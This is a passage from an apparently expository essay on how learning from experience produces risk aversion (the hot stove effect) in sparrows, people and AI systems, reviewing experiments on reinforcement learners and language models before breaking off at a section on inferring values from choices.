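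Some birds came to prefer the green sand and others the yellow. Ilan and colleagues attribute this difference to chance events during learning. Nearly half of sparrows would find nothing in their first seven green wells, which would give them good reason to doubt that green sand was worth searching.

A concave utility function could explain a preference for yellow if 80 seeds were worth less than ten times as much to a bird as one seed. This is possible, especially if other birds arrive to share a large find. But a concave utility function doesn't explain why some sparrows in the same conditions preferred green, unless their utility functions differed greatly.

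Many of the sparrows learned a risk aversion that seemed harmful, but Ilan and colleagues found that living in a group reduced the harm. Birds that avoided green wells could still eat from them by occasionally joining a bird that had found seeds there. In *Evolution of social learning*, Arbilly, Motro and colleagues (2011) likewise argue that when the best food patches are usually empty, foragers that learn alone will tend to avoid them, while foragers in groups have other ways to benefit from them.

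The sparrows and the bumblebees both chose between a constant and a variable source of food, but only the sparrows split into groups with opposite preferences. A likely reason is that the sparrows' variable source contained food less often. Two thirds of Real's variable flowers were empty, so a bee would usually find a full one within a few visits. A sparrow had to try ten green wells on average to find any seeds, which gave it more time to give up.

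### Stated odds and sampled outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from its outcomes instead of reading the odds. Researchers call this the description-experience gap. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, give the example of a choice between a 10% chance of losing 32 and a sure loss of 3. Most people who read the odds take the sure loss, but most who learn from experience take the gamble.

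Experimenters use three main designs to study choices from experience:

- In the sampling design, people draw freely from both options at no cost, then make one choice that counts.
- In the partial-feedback design, every draw counts, and people see only the payoff of the option they chose.
- In the full-feedback design, every draw counts, and people also see the forgone payoff.

Hertwig and Wulff report that, in a 2018 meta-analysis of the sampling design, the description–experience gap averaged 18.7 percentage points when people chose between a risky and a safe option, and 7 points when both options were risky. The gaps were similar with partial feedback, at 22.7 and 7.9 points.

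These figures measure how much more often people who learn from experience choose as if they gave a rare event too little weight for its probability. They therefore take more risks when the rare event is a loss and fewer when it is a prize. Relying on small samples would have the same effect. The hot stove effect can't be the main cause in the sampling design, because a bad draw there carries no penalty and gives people no reason to stop drawing.

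The gap is still important evidence about preferences. If people had a fixed attitude to risk and learned the odds accurately, they would make the same choices in both formats. A shift of nearly 19 points means that measured risk aversion depends substantially on how people learned about the risk. Other influences do not depend on the format. *Context dependency in risky decision making* (Park, Windschitl and colleagues, 2021) describes a computer game in which people took more risks with one hazard when another was more dangerous. The effect was equally strong whether they read the odds or watched examples.

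### Small samples against the hot stove effect

Reliance on small samples and the hot stove effect sometimes have opposite effects on people's choices. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009) compares the two in such a case. In an experiment in Japan, 42 students made 400 choices between two unmarked buttons in each of three problems. They did not know the odds and saw only the payoffs of the buttons they pressed. Barron and Erev had earlier given each of these problems to 48 people.

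| Gamble (mean 3.2) | Alternative | Small samples favour | Hot stove effect favours | Gamble chosen, Barron and Erev | Gamble chosen, Fujikawa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | Sure 3 | Gamble | Sure 3 | 63% | 48% |
| 10% chance of 32 | Sure 3 | Sure 3 | Sure 3 | 28% | 22% |

Barron and Erev's participants mostly chose the 80% gamble, which suggested that reliance on small samples influenced them more than the hot stove effect did. Fujikawa's participants were evenly divided, and he concluded that the two influences are about equally important. In the third problem, both groups split almost evenly (51% and 55%) between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3.

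The evidence for equal importance is modest. The difference between 63% and 48% is about two standard errors if people in the two experiments varied equally. The experiments were also run in separate laboratories, so the difference might come from the participants or the small payments (about a quarter of a US cent per point). Showing forgone payoffs to half the students would have been a more direct test.

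In Fujikawa's first problem, students chose the gamble on 48% of trials on average, but few individuals were close to that figure. Nine chose it on fewer than 10% of trials and five on more than 90%. Six of the nine chose it at most twice in 400 trials, as the hot stove effect would predict after an early failure. But two of those six never tried the gamble, so they could not have learned to avoid it from a bad payoff.

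### Showing people the payoffs they missed

Showing or hiding the payoffs of options people didn't choose changes what they know without changing what they earn. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) did this in an online experiment with 525 people, reported in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*. Each participant chose 100 times between a sure 250 points and a gamble that paid either 500 or 0.

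In one condition, the chance of winning 500 was always 50%, so the options had equal means. People who saw only their own payoffs chose the gamble 38% of the time, while those who also saw forgone payoffs chose it 44% of the time. A risk-neutral learner with full feedback should choose it half the time, so seeing the forgone payoffs removed about half of the 12-percentage-point shortfall. This estimate is rough because each group had fewer than a hundred people, but earlier experiments found an effect in the same direction. To explain the remaining caution, Konstantinidis and colleagues suggest that each additional point may matter less to people than the one before.

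In two other conditions, the odds changed steadily. The chance of winning rose from 1% to 100% for some people and fell from 100% to 1% for others, with the gamble becoming better or worse than the sure payoff halfway through. The next table shows how often people chose the better option in the second half:

| Feedback | Gamble improved | Gamble got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs only | 44% | 67% |
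| Forgone payoffs as well | 52% | 64% |

With partial feedback, people who abandon a poor gamble may not notice that it has improved. Full feedback, which should solve this problem, narrowed the difference between the conditions from 23 points to 12, but people still adapted more slowly to an improving gamble than to a worsening one. They did not choose the improving gamble more than half the time until after trial 75, although it had been the better option since trial 51.

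Konstantinidis and colleagues conclude that the hot stove effect only partly explains the slow response. They also attribute it to "stickiness", the lasting influence of early experience. The people whose choices depended most on recent payoffs adapted best.

A general preference for the safe option could also contribute. In both halves of the experiment, people chose the better option more often when it was the safe one. Learning faster from bad surprises than from good ones would produce this preference even with full feedback. A learner whose learning rate is twice as high for bad surprises would switch to the improving gamble only once its chance of paying 500 reached two in three, around trial 67. Konstantinidis and colleagues could not test this possibility because none of the three models they fitted had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises.

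The fitted models seem to be missing something. With full feedback, the typical learning rate was 0.12 when the gamble got worse and 0.06 when it improved. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so the two groups should have started with similar learning rates. Either people learn faster in some circumstances than in others, or the different rates reflect a bias that the model leaves out.

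### How long early luck lasts

Experimenters can also control luck directly. Kóbor, Kardos and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, asked 80 young adults to inflate 30 virtual balloons. Each pump earned more points than the one before, but participants lost all of a balloon's points if it burst. The first five or ten balloons could take 12 to 15 pumps for one group and only four or five for the other. After that, both groups had the same mixture of balloons.

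People who started with ten lucky balloons made 3.6 more pumps per balloon on the next five than people who started with ten unlucky ones. By the last five balloons, the difference had fallen to about 1.5 pumps. When the initial run was five balloons instead of ten, the difference fell from 3.3 to 1.5. People made most of the adjustment soon after their luck changed, and doubling the length of the initial run did not reliably alter how they adjusted.

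In a second experiment, 90 people pumped ten balloons, took a short pause, and then pumped 30 more. People with an unlucky start at first pumped 1.7 times fewer per balloon than those with an ordinary start, but the difference disappeared by the end. A lucky start had no lasting effect.

These results appear to show that the effects of early bad luck last longer than those of early good luck, as the hot stove effect predicts. But the unlucky start also differed more from the ordinary one than the lucky start did. The initial balloons could take an average of 4.6 pumps in the unlucky condition, 10.6 in the ordinary condition and 13.8 in the lucky condition.

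The results limit how far path dependence extends, but they don't count heavily against the theory, because models of learning predict permanent differences mainly when people stop trying an option altogether. In the experiment by Kóbor and colleagues, every participant had to keep inflating balloons and so kept receiving new evidence. Even a cautious person who successfully made six pumps learned that a balloon could take six. The influence of early luck faded, but sometimes slowly. Kóbor and colleagues also describe a study by Koscielniak and colleagues in which three rigged balloons were enough to leave a difference in every later phase of the task.

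### Economic crises and careers

Large economic shocks seem to have a similar effect outside the laboratory. Kóbor and colleagues cite survey research in which people who had lived through such shocks were more cautious with money later in life and less likely to own shares. Recent experiences had more influence, but ones from many years earlier still mattered.

These findings are hard to interpret because people are not randomly assigned to recessions. Generations that lived through different economies also differ in wealth, education and expected pensions. A crisis may make people poorer, which would make an agent with a concave utility function more cautious even if its beliefs did not change. The crisis may also teach people something true about how far markets can fall. Similar doubts apply to the executives who took on less debt after working at troubled firms.

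An experiment can remove some of these confounds. Kóbor and colleagues describe simulated stock markets in which some participants invested through an initial crash or boom, while others only studied a graph of it. Participants who had invested through a crash then took less risk than those who had only seen the graph, and those who had invested through a boom took more. Living through the events therefore affected risk-taking beyond any effect of the information in the graph.

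The hot stove effect cannot fully explain this for shares, because someone who has sold all their shares can still follow the market in the news and see what they would have earned. Their caution can outlast a recovery only if they don't look, or if they give more weight to losses they suffered than to gains they observed. The effect more plausibly explains the executives' caution, because a firm that avoids debt seldom finds out how it would have done with more debt.

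### Copying other people

Copying can help people out of learned caution even if most of the people they copy are cautious. In the model of Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, people see what others choose but not what they earn. A person's chance of choosing the gamble is a weighted average of two quantities, their own softmax probability and a probability based on the group's choices:

chance = (1 − σ) × own probability + σ × Nᵣ^θ / (Nᵣ^θ + Nₛ^θ)

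Here σ is the weight the person gives to copying, and Nᵣ and Nₛ are the numbers of people who last chose the risky and safe options. The exponent θ sets how strongly the person favours the majority. When θ is 1, each option's influence is proportional to the number of people who chose it, and a larger θ gives the majority's option more than its proportional share.

Suppose a person has had bad luck and would choose the gamble only 5% of the time alone, while 30% of their group chooses it. With a copying weight of 0.25, the results are:

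| Copying | Chance of choosing the gamble | Average wait until the next try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20 trials |
| θ = 1 | 11% | 9 trials |
| θ = 2 | 8% | 13 trials |
| θ = 4 | 4.6% | 22 trials |

The group is cautious, but less so than this person, so moderate copying leads them to try the gamble again sooner, which gives them a chance to correct their estimate of it. As more people return to the gamble, the group they copy chooses it more often. If a majority comes to favour the gamble, conformity strengthens that preference. Very strong conformity can instead keep a group choosing whichever option was popular at first.

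Toyokawa and Gaissmaier tested these predictions in an online experiment with 585 people, 185 working alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. The best option was risky in three tasks and safe in the fourth. Participants in groups gave copying an average weight of 8% to 12%, with a moderate tendency to favour the majority. In every task, people who copied more also took more risks. This helped them when the risky option was better, but slightly harmed their choices when the safe option was better.

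The benefit of copying was limited, and most people remained risk averse. One reason is that people did not copy very much, and another is that most learned slowly, with average learning rates between 0.10 and 0.21 in the tasks where the risky option had the higher average payoff. The hot stove effect is weak at such rates, so there was little for copying to correct. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier note that people have shown learning rates above 0.5 in tasks where the odds change, so both the effect and the benefit of copying may be larger there.

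Their simulations also suggest that variety can help a group. In groups of five, the average member chose the better gamble more often when members had different learning rates than when all were identical. The fast learners gained most, because they would have been the most cautious alone. Variety in how much members copied had the opposite effect. Those who copied least gained little from the group, and those who copied most hardly used their own experience.

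Copying may work differently if people can see what others earn. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier cite research suggesting that copying successful people encourages risk taking whether or not the risk is worthwhile, because some people who gamble will do very well by luck alone.

In experiments, sparrows relied more on copying others when they had more to learn. *Social demonstration of colour preference improves the learning of associated demonstrated actions* describes two earlier results. Sparrows that already knew how to open covered wells learned for themselves which markings meant food, and could choose differently from the birds they had watched. Sparrows that also had to learn how to open the covers copied the other birds' choices. In *Increased initial task difficulty drives social foragers to develop sub-optimal conformity*, inexperienced sparrows kept preferring the kind of well that other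 birds had demonstrated, even though competitors were quickly emptying those wells. A difficult task can therefore make a group's choices more uniform without improving them.

### Learning or lasting preference

Some risk aversion doesn't come from learning during an experiment. The participants in Bernheim and colleagues' 2026 experiments knew the odds and still avoided small risks. They may have learned this caution from earlier experience, but a laboratory experiment can't distinguish a habit learned years ago from a preference a person has always had.

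Learning within the task still appears to be a major cause of caution when people have to discover the odds. In the simplest condition of Konstantinidis and colleagues' experiment, showing people the payoffs they had forgone removed about half of the average caution. This share should be larger when people learn quickly and can avoid an option completely, and smaller when they learn slowly or have to keep sampling.

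The balloon experiments give a rough estimate of how much early luck contributes to differences between people. Kóbor and colleagues gave two groups different luck, so the variance this created can be compared with the variance among people who had the same luck. Just after ten lucky or unlucky balloons, luck accounted for about 56% of the combined variance, but its share fell to 17% by the last five balloons. When the lucky or unlucky start lasted only five balloons, the share fell from 77% to 40%. In the second experiment, the difference between an unlucky and an ordinary start accounted for 16% of the variance at first and almost none at the end.

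Everyone in the same condition received balloons that would burst after the same number of pumps, so the remaining differences must come from something other than luck with the balloons, such as different starting expectations, ways of learning or attitudes to risk. These differences were substantial, with a standard deviation of up to 1.9 pumps per balloon. They were consistent across a whole session, but we cannot tell from this experiment whether they would last a month.

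Researchers often treat a person's fitted learning rate (alpha) and inverse temperature (beta) as lasting traits. In Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's tasks where the risky option paid more on average, people whose fitted values made them more susceptible to the hot stove effect chose more cautiously. An increase of one in alpha × (beta + 1) corresponded to a fall in risky choices from 50% to about 28%. But the researchers estimated these values from the same choices they used the values to explain. Estimates from a separate task would be stronger evidence that the values caused the caution.

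Comparisons between tasks give little support to the idea that each person has a single, stable attitude to risk. Kóbor and colleagues note that people's answers to questionnaires about risk correlate poorly with the risks they take in experiments. In Fujikawa's individual results, how often a student chose the 80% gamble was almost uncorrelated with how often the same student chose the 10% gamble, although the alternative to each was a certain payoff of 3. One student always chose the 10% gamble and never chose the 80% gamble.

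The students may still have had lasting traits despite the lack of correlation. A student who relied heavily on small samples would tend to choose the 80% gamble and avoid the 10% one, which could hide a general liking or dislike of risk. Giving each person the same gamble several times, with new buttons and newly drawn outcomes each time, would separate lasting preferences from luck more clearly.

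## Do AI systems that learn from experience show the same pattern?

AI systems learn from experience in two ways. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine how it responds to an input. Learning within a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and the model instead uses a record of earlier choices and payoffs included in its input. Either could in principle produce learned risk aversion. Simple trained agents, such as Niv and colleagues' simulated bees, do show it, but most experiments on language models have not tested for it.

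### Training and prompts

An agent that trains by trial and error usually observes only the payoffs of the actions it takes, so the hot stove effect can arise just as it does in a bandit problem. It could also arise when developers reward a language model for good answers, because the model can't be rewarded for an approach it has stopped trying. But a language model first learns to predict human text, so it may have copied any caution it shows from the people who wrote that text.

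The main mechanisms from the earlier sections apply differently to the two kinds of learning:

| Mechanism | Training by trial and error | Learning within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hot stove effect | Possible if the agent sees only its own payoffs | Possible only if the model also chooses what to sample |
| Reliance on few or recent payoffs | Possible, especially with a high learning rate | Possible with any history |
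| Unequal response to good and bad surprises | Possible | Possible |
| Lasting effect of early luck | Until further training corrects it | Until the history leaves the prompt |

Copies of a trained model share the same weights, so chance events in training affect them all in the same way. They can still behave differently because their output is partly random, or because their prompts contain different histories.

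### Freezing the estimates

Stopping training can make a temporary error permanent. The softmax learner with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 3 chooses between a sure payoff and a normally distributed gamble with the same mean and a variance of 1. Its estimate of the gamble keeps changing while it learns, and in the long run it chooses the gamble 18% of the time. If its developers stop training at an arbitrary moment, freeze the estimate, and make the agent always take the option that looks better, an agent whose estimate is below the sure payoff at that moment will never choose the gamble again.

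The agent will then always refuse the gamble if its last estimate was too low. Low estimates last longer than high ones, so the chance of this is above one half. Weighting each estimate by the average wait until the next try gives:

chance = (0.5 + exp(beta²V/2) × Φ(beta × √V)) / (1 + exp(beta²V/2))

Here V is the variance of the estimates from the earlier derivation, 1/3 in this case, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the developers repeated the training many times, about 87% of the agents would always take the sure payoff and the rest would always gamble. With an alpha of 0.1, 64% would always take the sure payoff. If the agent saw forgone payoffs during training, the figure would be 50% at any alpha.

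### Agents that can run out of resources

An agent may also avoid risk because a large loss would stop it from acting again. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse agents that add each reward to a budget and must stop when it reaches zero. These agents already know the odds, so they have nothing to learn, and they maximise their total expected reward with no separate penalty for risk.

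The value of an action to such an agent has two parts:

value = expected reward with losses capped at the budget + expected value of continuing if the agent survives

Capping losses at the agent's budget encourages risk taking, but the agent also has a reason to be cautious, because it forfeits all its later rewards if it runs out of money.

In one of their examples, a silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chance. Without the threat of ruin, silver is better on every flip, since it pays $1 on average and gold pays nothing. Now suppose the agent has only $1. The table gives its expected final budget, assuming that it makes the best choice in every later round:

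| Rounds left | Silver first | Gold first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

With one or three rounds left, the agent should flip the gold coin, because it can lose only $1. With ten rounds left, it should protect its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that a low budget can make an agent seek risk when few rounds remain and avoid it when many do. With a large enough budget, the agent takes the action with the highest mean reward. An observer might think the agent's attitude to risk had changed, even though its rewards and the odds stayed the same.

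The cap creates a conflict if someone else has to bear the agent's excess losses. For example, an AI assistant estimates that a user's satisfaction is 10 and that the user will leave if it falls to zero. The assistant has one reply left. A moderately detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 20 otherwise, for a mean of 7. A very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and subtracts 100 otherwise, for a mean of 4.5. With losses capped at 10, the means become 8 and 9, so the assistant gives the very detailed answer.

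Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change this choice, because the assistant would still count it as only 10. Rewarding a different action can change it. If the assistant asked the user for more information, the result would always be neutral, so a large enough reward for that result would make asking the best choice. This solution requires an action that cannot lead to the outcomes the designer wants to avoid.

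The risk of ruin causes a different kind of caution from the hot stove effect. The agent already has the true odds, so teaching it the odds would not remove this caution. But ruin could also limit learning, because a bankrupt agent gathers no more evidence. Developers can restart an agent that fails in a simulation, but they may not be able to restart one that has lost real money.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried the coin problem on five language models, though they did not claim the results as statistical evidence. With ten rounds left, all five chose silver. With three rounds left, the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose gold when the prompt encouraged extensive reasoning and silver when it told them to keep their reasoning short. The other two models chose silver. One of these, GPT-4o, counted a loss of $10 even though only $1 was at stake,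 so its caution seems to have come from an incomplete calculation.

### A measure of rationality

An observer who knows the true values of an agent's options can measure what its mistakes cost. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the rational value loss of an action as:

loss = true value of the best action − true value of the chosen action

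The true values are those in the environment where people will use the agent. Qian and colleagues define the rational risk gap as the difference between the total expected loss over a task and the average total in training. They prove that part of this gap is limited by how much the environment changes after training. The other part depends on the learning algorithm, and its limit is looser when the algorithm can fit a wider range of value functions.

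By this measure, a learner can be irrational even if it responds sensibly to its evidence. In the first section's example, a learner estimated the slot machine's mean payoff at 3.75 and took the sure 5 instead. Since the true mean is 6, each such choice has a loss of 1. A learner that overrated a machine with a true mean of 4 would also lose 1 each time it played. The measure gives the size of the loss but not whether the agent was too cautious or too bold. If the two options had equal means, even an extremely cautious learner would have a loss of zero.

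Because developers often don't know the true values, Qian and colleagues also propose a practical version that uses the agent's own estimates. In the slot machine example, this version would not detect the hot stove effect, since taking 5 instead of an estimated 3.75 looks like the best choice. Its guarantee depends on how close the estimates are to the true values, and estimates of avoided options are often the least accurate.

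They tested the theory with a Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, in two small simulated worlds called Taxi and Cliff Walking. During training, but not in the test, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. The more often this happened, the larger the rational risk gap was. In Cliff Walking, this may be partly because the agent learned to stay away from the edge in case a random move pushed it over, a precaution that was unnecessary in the test.

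### Differences between training runs

Qian and colleagues ran each training method with five random seeds. The table gives some of their average rational risk gaps, with the spread across runs, apparently one standard deviation:

| Training method | Taxi | Cliff Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.3 ± 22.9 | 206.7 ± 26.5 |
| Strong penalty on large weights (0.001) | 15.1 ± 5.7 | 150.1 ± 18.1 |
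| Weaker penalty (0.00001) | 27.0 ± 25.0 | 167.8 ± 12.8 |

In Taxi, the spread for standard training is about two thirds of the average, so two runs of the same algorithm can produce agents of very different quality. In Cliff Walking, it is only 13% of the average. Five runs are too few to measure the spread precisely or to be confident about every effect of the penalty. Qian and colleagues report full agreement with their predictions, but in Cliff Walking a penalty of 0.000001 made no difference, while penalties ten times larger and ten times smaller both reduced the gap.

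These results show that identical learners can diverge, but not that some became more cautious than others. A random seed may determine a network's initial weights as well as the events it experiences. To isolate the effect of luck, an experimenter could start every run with the same weights and vary only the payoffs.

### Stated odds and supplied histories

Language models can read the odds or a record of outcomes, so researchers can test them for something like the description-experience gap in people. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 language models with 360 people in the United States. Seven were commercial models, seven were finished models with publicly available weights, and six were intermediate versions saved during training. The models and people chose between these pairs:

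| First option | Second option | Mean payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | Sure 3,500 | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared with losses in place of gains. Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The researchers varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. This gave 324 questions, and they asked each model every question ten times.

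They then measured how closely each model's choices across the questions correlated with those of a risk-neutral maximiser. The commercial models fell into two groups:

| Group | Correlation with the maximiser |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Conversational models: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Below 0.50 |
| People | 0.14 |

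Models in the same group had correlations above 0.8 with each other, but usually about 0.6 or less with models in the other group. No commercial model correlated strongly with people, and the highest correlation was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. People's low correlation with the maximiser is partly due to the choice of questions, because the researchers wanted gambles on which people tend not to maximise expected payoffs.

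When histories replaced stated odds, the commercial reasoning models changed only moderately, with the largest change in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conversational models became much less like the maximiser and more like people. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also changed considerably, so training in reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will use a history well. People, by contrast, chose more like the maximiser when they saw histories.

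Much of the change in the conversational models came from choosing less consistently. Ge and colleagues fitted a model with an inverse temperature, beta, which is higher when choices are more consistent and which they capped at 1,000. For gains, beta fell from 221 to 4.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 181 to 11 for DeepSeek-Chat. For GPT-5.1 it fell only from 1,000 to 460, so the model still nearly always chose the option that looked better.

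The fitted attitudes to risk are less reliable. In the main model, people were nearly risk-neutral when the odds were stated, with a curvature of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is neutral and 0 is extremely risk-averse. The same people's curvature was 0.04 in a second model that fitted the data about as well. Ge and colleagues therefore advise interpreting these numbers cautiously.

A short history can also give the worse option a higher average payoff, as would happen in about 41% of independently drawn 20-payoff histories for the third pair of gambles. A model that averages the payoffs correctly will then choose the worse option, so a fair test should compare the model with a maximiser that uses the averages in the history. The near-perfect fit for GPT-5.1 suggests that Ge and colleagues made this comparison.

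They attribute the difference between the two groups mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct belonged to the conversational group and its mathematical version to the reasoning group. In the Olmo models, later training on preferred answers and rewards had no systematic effect on the fitted values, so there is no sign that rewards made these models more cautious.

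The hot stove effect could not occur in this experiment because the models received payoffs from both options and had no control over how many they saw from each.

### A hundred choices with full feedback

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) let models build a history through their own choices. They gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people one of four tasks, each with 100 choices. After every choice, the participants saw their own payoff and the forgone payoff.

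In two of the tasks, the choice was between a gamble and a sure 0. The table shows how often each group gambled. The ranges for the language models cover two ways of presenting the history, as a running conversation or as a complete list in each prompt. The last row gives the prediction for the learner from an earlier section that remembers only each option's last payoff.

| Chooser | Rare disaster: +1 (90%) or −10 | Rare prize: −1 (90%) or +10 |
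|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74–85% | 14–16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82–90% | 33–49% |
| Learner with an alpha of 1 | 86% | 14% |

The models and people all tended to choose as though rare events mattered too little, so in both tasks they favoured the option with the slightly lower mean. But the models seem to have done so because they relied heavily on the latest payoffs. Across all four tasks, 78–91% of their choices matched whichever option had paid more in the previous round, compared with 67% for people. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the gamble on the next trial and returned to it on the trial after that.

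People responded to rare events in a more complicated way. The effect of a rare event on their choices was weakest three trials after it happened, and then grew. They were also more likely to switch after a surprise, even when their choice had turned out to be right. After taking the sure 0, they chose the gamble on the next trial 58% of the time if they saw that it would have lost 10, but 48% of the time if they saw that it would have paid 1.

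The hot stove effect cannot occur under full feedback, because learners also see the payoffs of the options they did not choose. If those payoffs were hidden, the learner with an alpha of 1 would choose the gamble with the rare disaster only 34% of the time, and a language model that relied as heavily on recent payoffs might show a similar drop.

Horowitz and Plonsky tested models from 2024, and their results may not apply to later ones. Ge and colleagues' results suggest that newer reasoning models can make good use of a whole history, at least when given one. This doesn't show that the models also gather evidence well.

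### Models that choose what to sample

In a standard bandit task, a model has to gather its own evidence. In *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared commercial language models with existing human data on two such tasks. The first had two options with fixed mean rewards and lasted ten rounds, with data from 45 people. The second had four options whose mean rewards drifted over 300 rounds, with data from 31 people. Earlier studies had mostly used only two options.

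To separate random exploration from deliberate exploration, they fitted a softmax rule with two extra terms. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to:

exp(beta × (estimated value + φ × uncertainty + ρ if it was the last choice))

A positive φ means that the chooser favours options it knows less about, and a positive ρ means that it tends to repeat its last choice. In the two-option task, the basic models showed little deliberate exploration. Reasoning models and basic models prompted to think aloud showed more, and some showed more than humans did.

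In the task with drifting means, φ was negative for every language model, although reasoning brought it closer to zero. A negative φ could make the hot stove effect worse. Suppose a learner with a beta of 1 has the same estimate for two options but is uncertain about only one. If φ is −0.5 and the uncertainty is 1, the learner chooses the uncertain option 38% of the time. If the uncertainty rises to 3 while the learner avoids that option, the share falls to 18%. With a φ of +0.5, the same increase in uncertainty would raise the share from 62% to 82%.

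People earned the most in the drifting task. The basic models fell behind much faster, but reasoning brought performance close to the human level in some cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models committed too strongly to certain options early on and were slow to detect that the payoffs were changing.

Still, the experiment doesn't show whether these models avoid risk. All the options in each task had equally variable payoffs, so preferring one could not be a preference for safety. A negative φ in the fitted rule could also result from something other than an aversion to unfamiliar options, such as poor tracking of the drifting means.

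### Differences between language models at poker

Newer models differ consistently in how readily they enter risky situations. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released in 2026 on no-limit Texas Hold'em. Each model first played against copies of itself in 30 sessions of 100 hands. GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands and raised before the first shared cards in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered 18–23% and raised in 6–15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro were in between.

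The differences between models were larger than the variation between one model's sessions, so luck within a session can't explain them. When the six models played each other, four kept roughly the same style, while GPT-5.4 entered and raised even more often and Gemini less often. GPT-5.4 won about 31% of hands at the mixed tables and Gemini 8%, but these figures don't include what each lost on other hands.

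The models also responded differently to higher stakes. Rong and colleagues raised the big blind, a compulsory bet, from 10 to 200 chips in three steps while every player still started with 1,000. The share of hands Claude entered fell by nearly five percentage points with each step. GPT-5.4 responded mainly by raising less often, and Gemini hardly changed. Most models played more cautiously when they had fewer chips than the other players. This resembles the caution that Jarne Ornia and colleagues' theory predicts for an agent with a low budget and a long future.

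Poker is an imperfect measure of attitudes to risk because folding a weak hand may also be the choice with the highest mean payoff. A model that enters few hands could be cautious, skilful, or poor at judging its chances. The experiment also doesn't show how the models acquired their styles, which they may have learned from rewards or copied from text about poker. Someone would have to train GPT-5.4 again with a different seed to find out whether its style was an accident of its training run.

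### How to test language models for the hot stove effect

An experiment needs three features to isolate the hot stove effect. The model must choose what to sample, it must not see forgone payoffs, and it must choose between a safer and a riskier option whose means the experimenter controls. None of these experiments has all three:

| Experiment | Model chooses what to sample | Forgone payoffs hidden | Safe and risky options with controlled means |
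|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Horowitz and Plonsky | Yes, but sees both payoffs anyway | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rong and colleagues | Yes | In part | No |

A small change to Horowitz and Plonsky's design would be enough to test whether the hot stove effect explains a model's caution. The model could face the choice that Konstantinidis and colleagues gave people, between a sure payoff and an even gamble with the same mean. In half of the conversations, it would also see what the option it didn't choose would have paid. If the model was equally cautious in both halves, its caution would more likely come from its training or from how it interprets payoffs than from the hot stove effect.

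The experimenter could also give each completed history to a fresh copy of the model and ask it to estimate the gamble's mean. If the fresh copy summarized unlucky histories accurately, that would show that the problem lay in the evidence the first copy had gathered.

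## What goes wrong when values are inferred from the choices of limited learners?

An experimenter testing a language model can see every payoff it received, but an observer trying to infer a person's values often sees only her choices. If bad luck has taught her to avoid a gamble, the observer may mistake her caution for a dislike of risk. An AI assistant that acts on this mistake will steer her away from an option that would serve her better.

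### Reward inference

Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, means using an agent's behaviour to estimate what it values. Those values are represented by a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, using a given reward function to find behaviour that earns a high total.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes two motives that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000 for inferring rewards from behaviour: to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function that would make an artificial agent behave well at a particular task. Engineers have since inferred reward functions from expert drivers and used them to guide self-driving cars in places that the demonstrations did not cover.

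An observer needs an assumption about how values lead to choices. The usual one is that people are noisily rational: they know what each option is worth to them but choose by softmax, so they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. This is the choice rule of the earlier sections, with true values in place of learned estimates. When there are two options, the observer can run the rule backwards:

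inferred difference in value = (1/beta) × log(share choosing the first option / share choosing the second)

If a person with a beta of 1 chooses the slot machine over a sure 5 on 73% of trials, the formula gives a difference of 1, so the machine must be worth 6 to her.

Even when the assumption is right, choices reveal only differences in value. Adding 10 to the value of both options would leave her choices unchanged. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 result by van der Laan and colleagues that removes this ambiguity if the observer knows a way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. The ambiguity does little harm here because adding the same amount to both options doesn't change which is better, but a wrong assumption about what the person knows can do much more harm.

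### The misread learner

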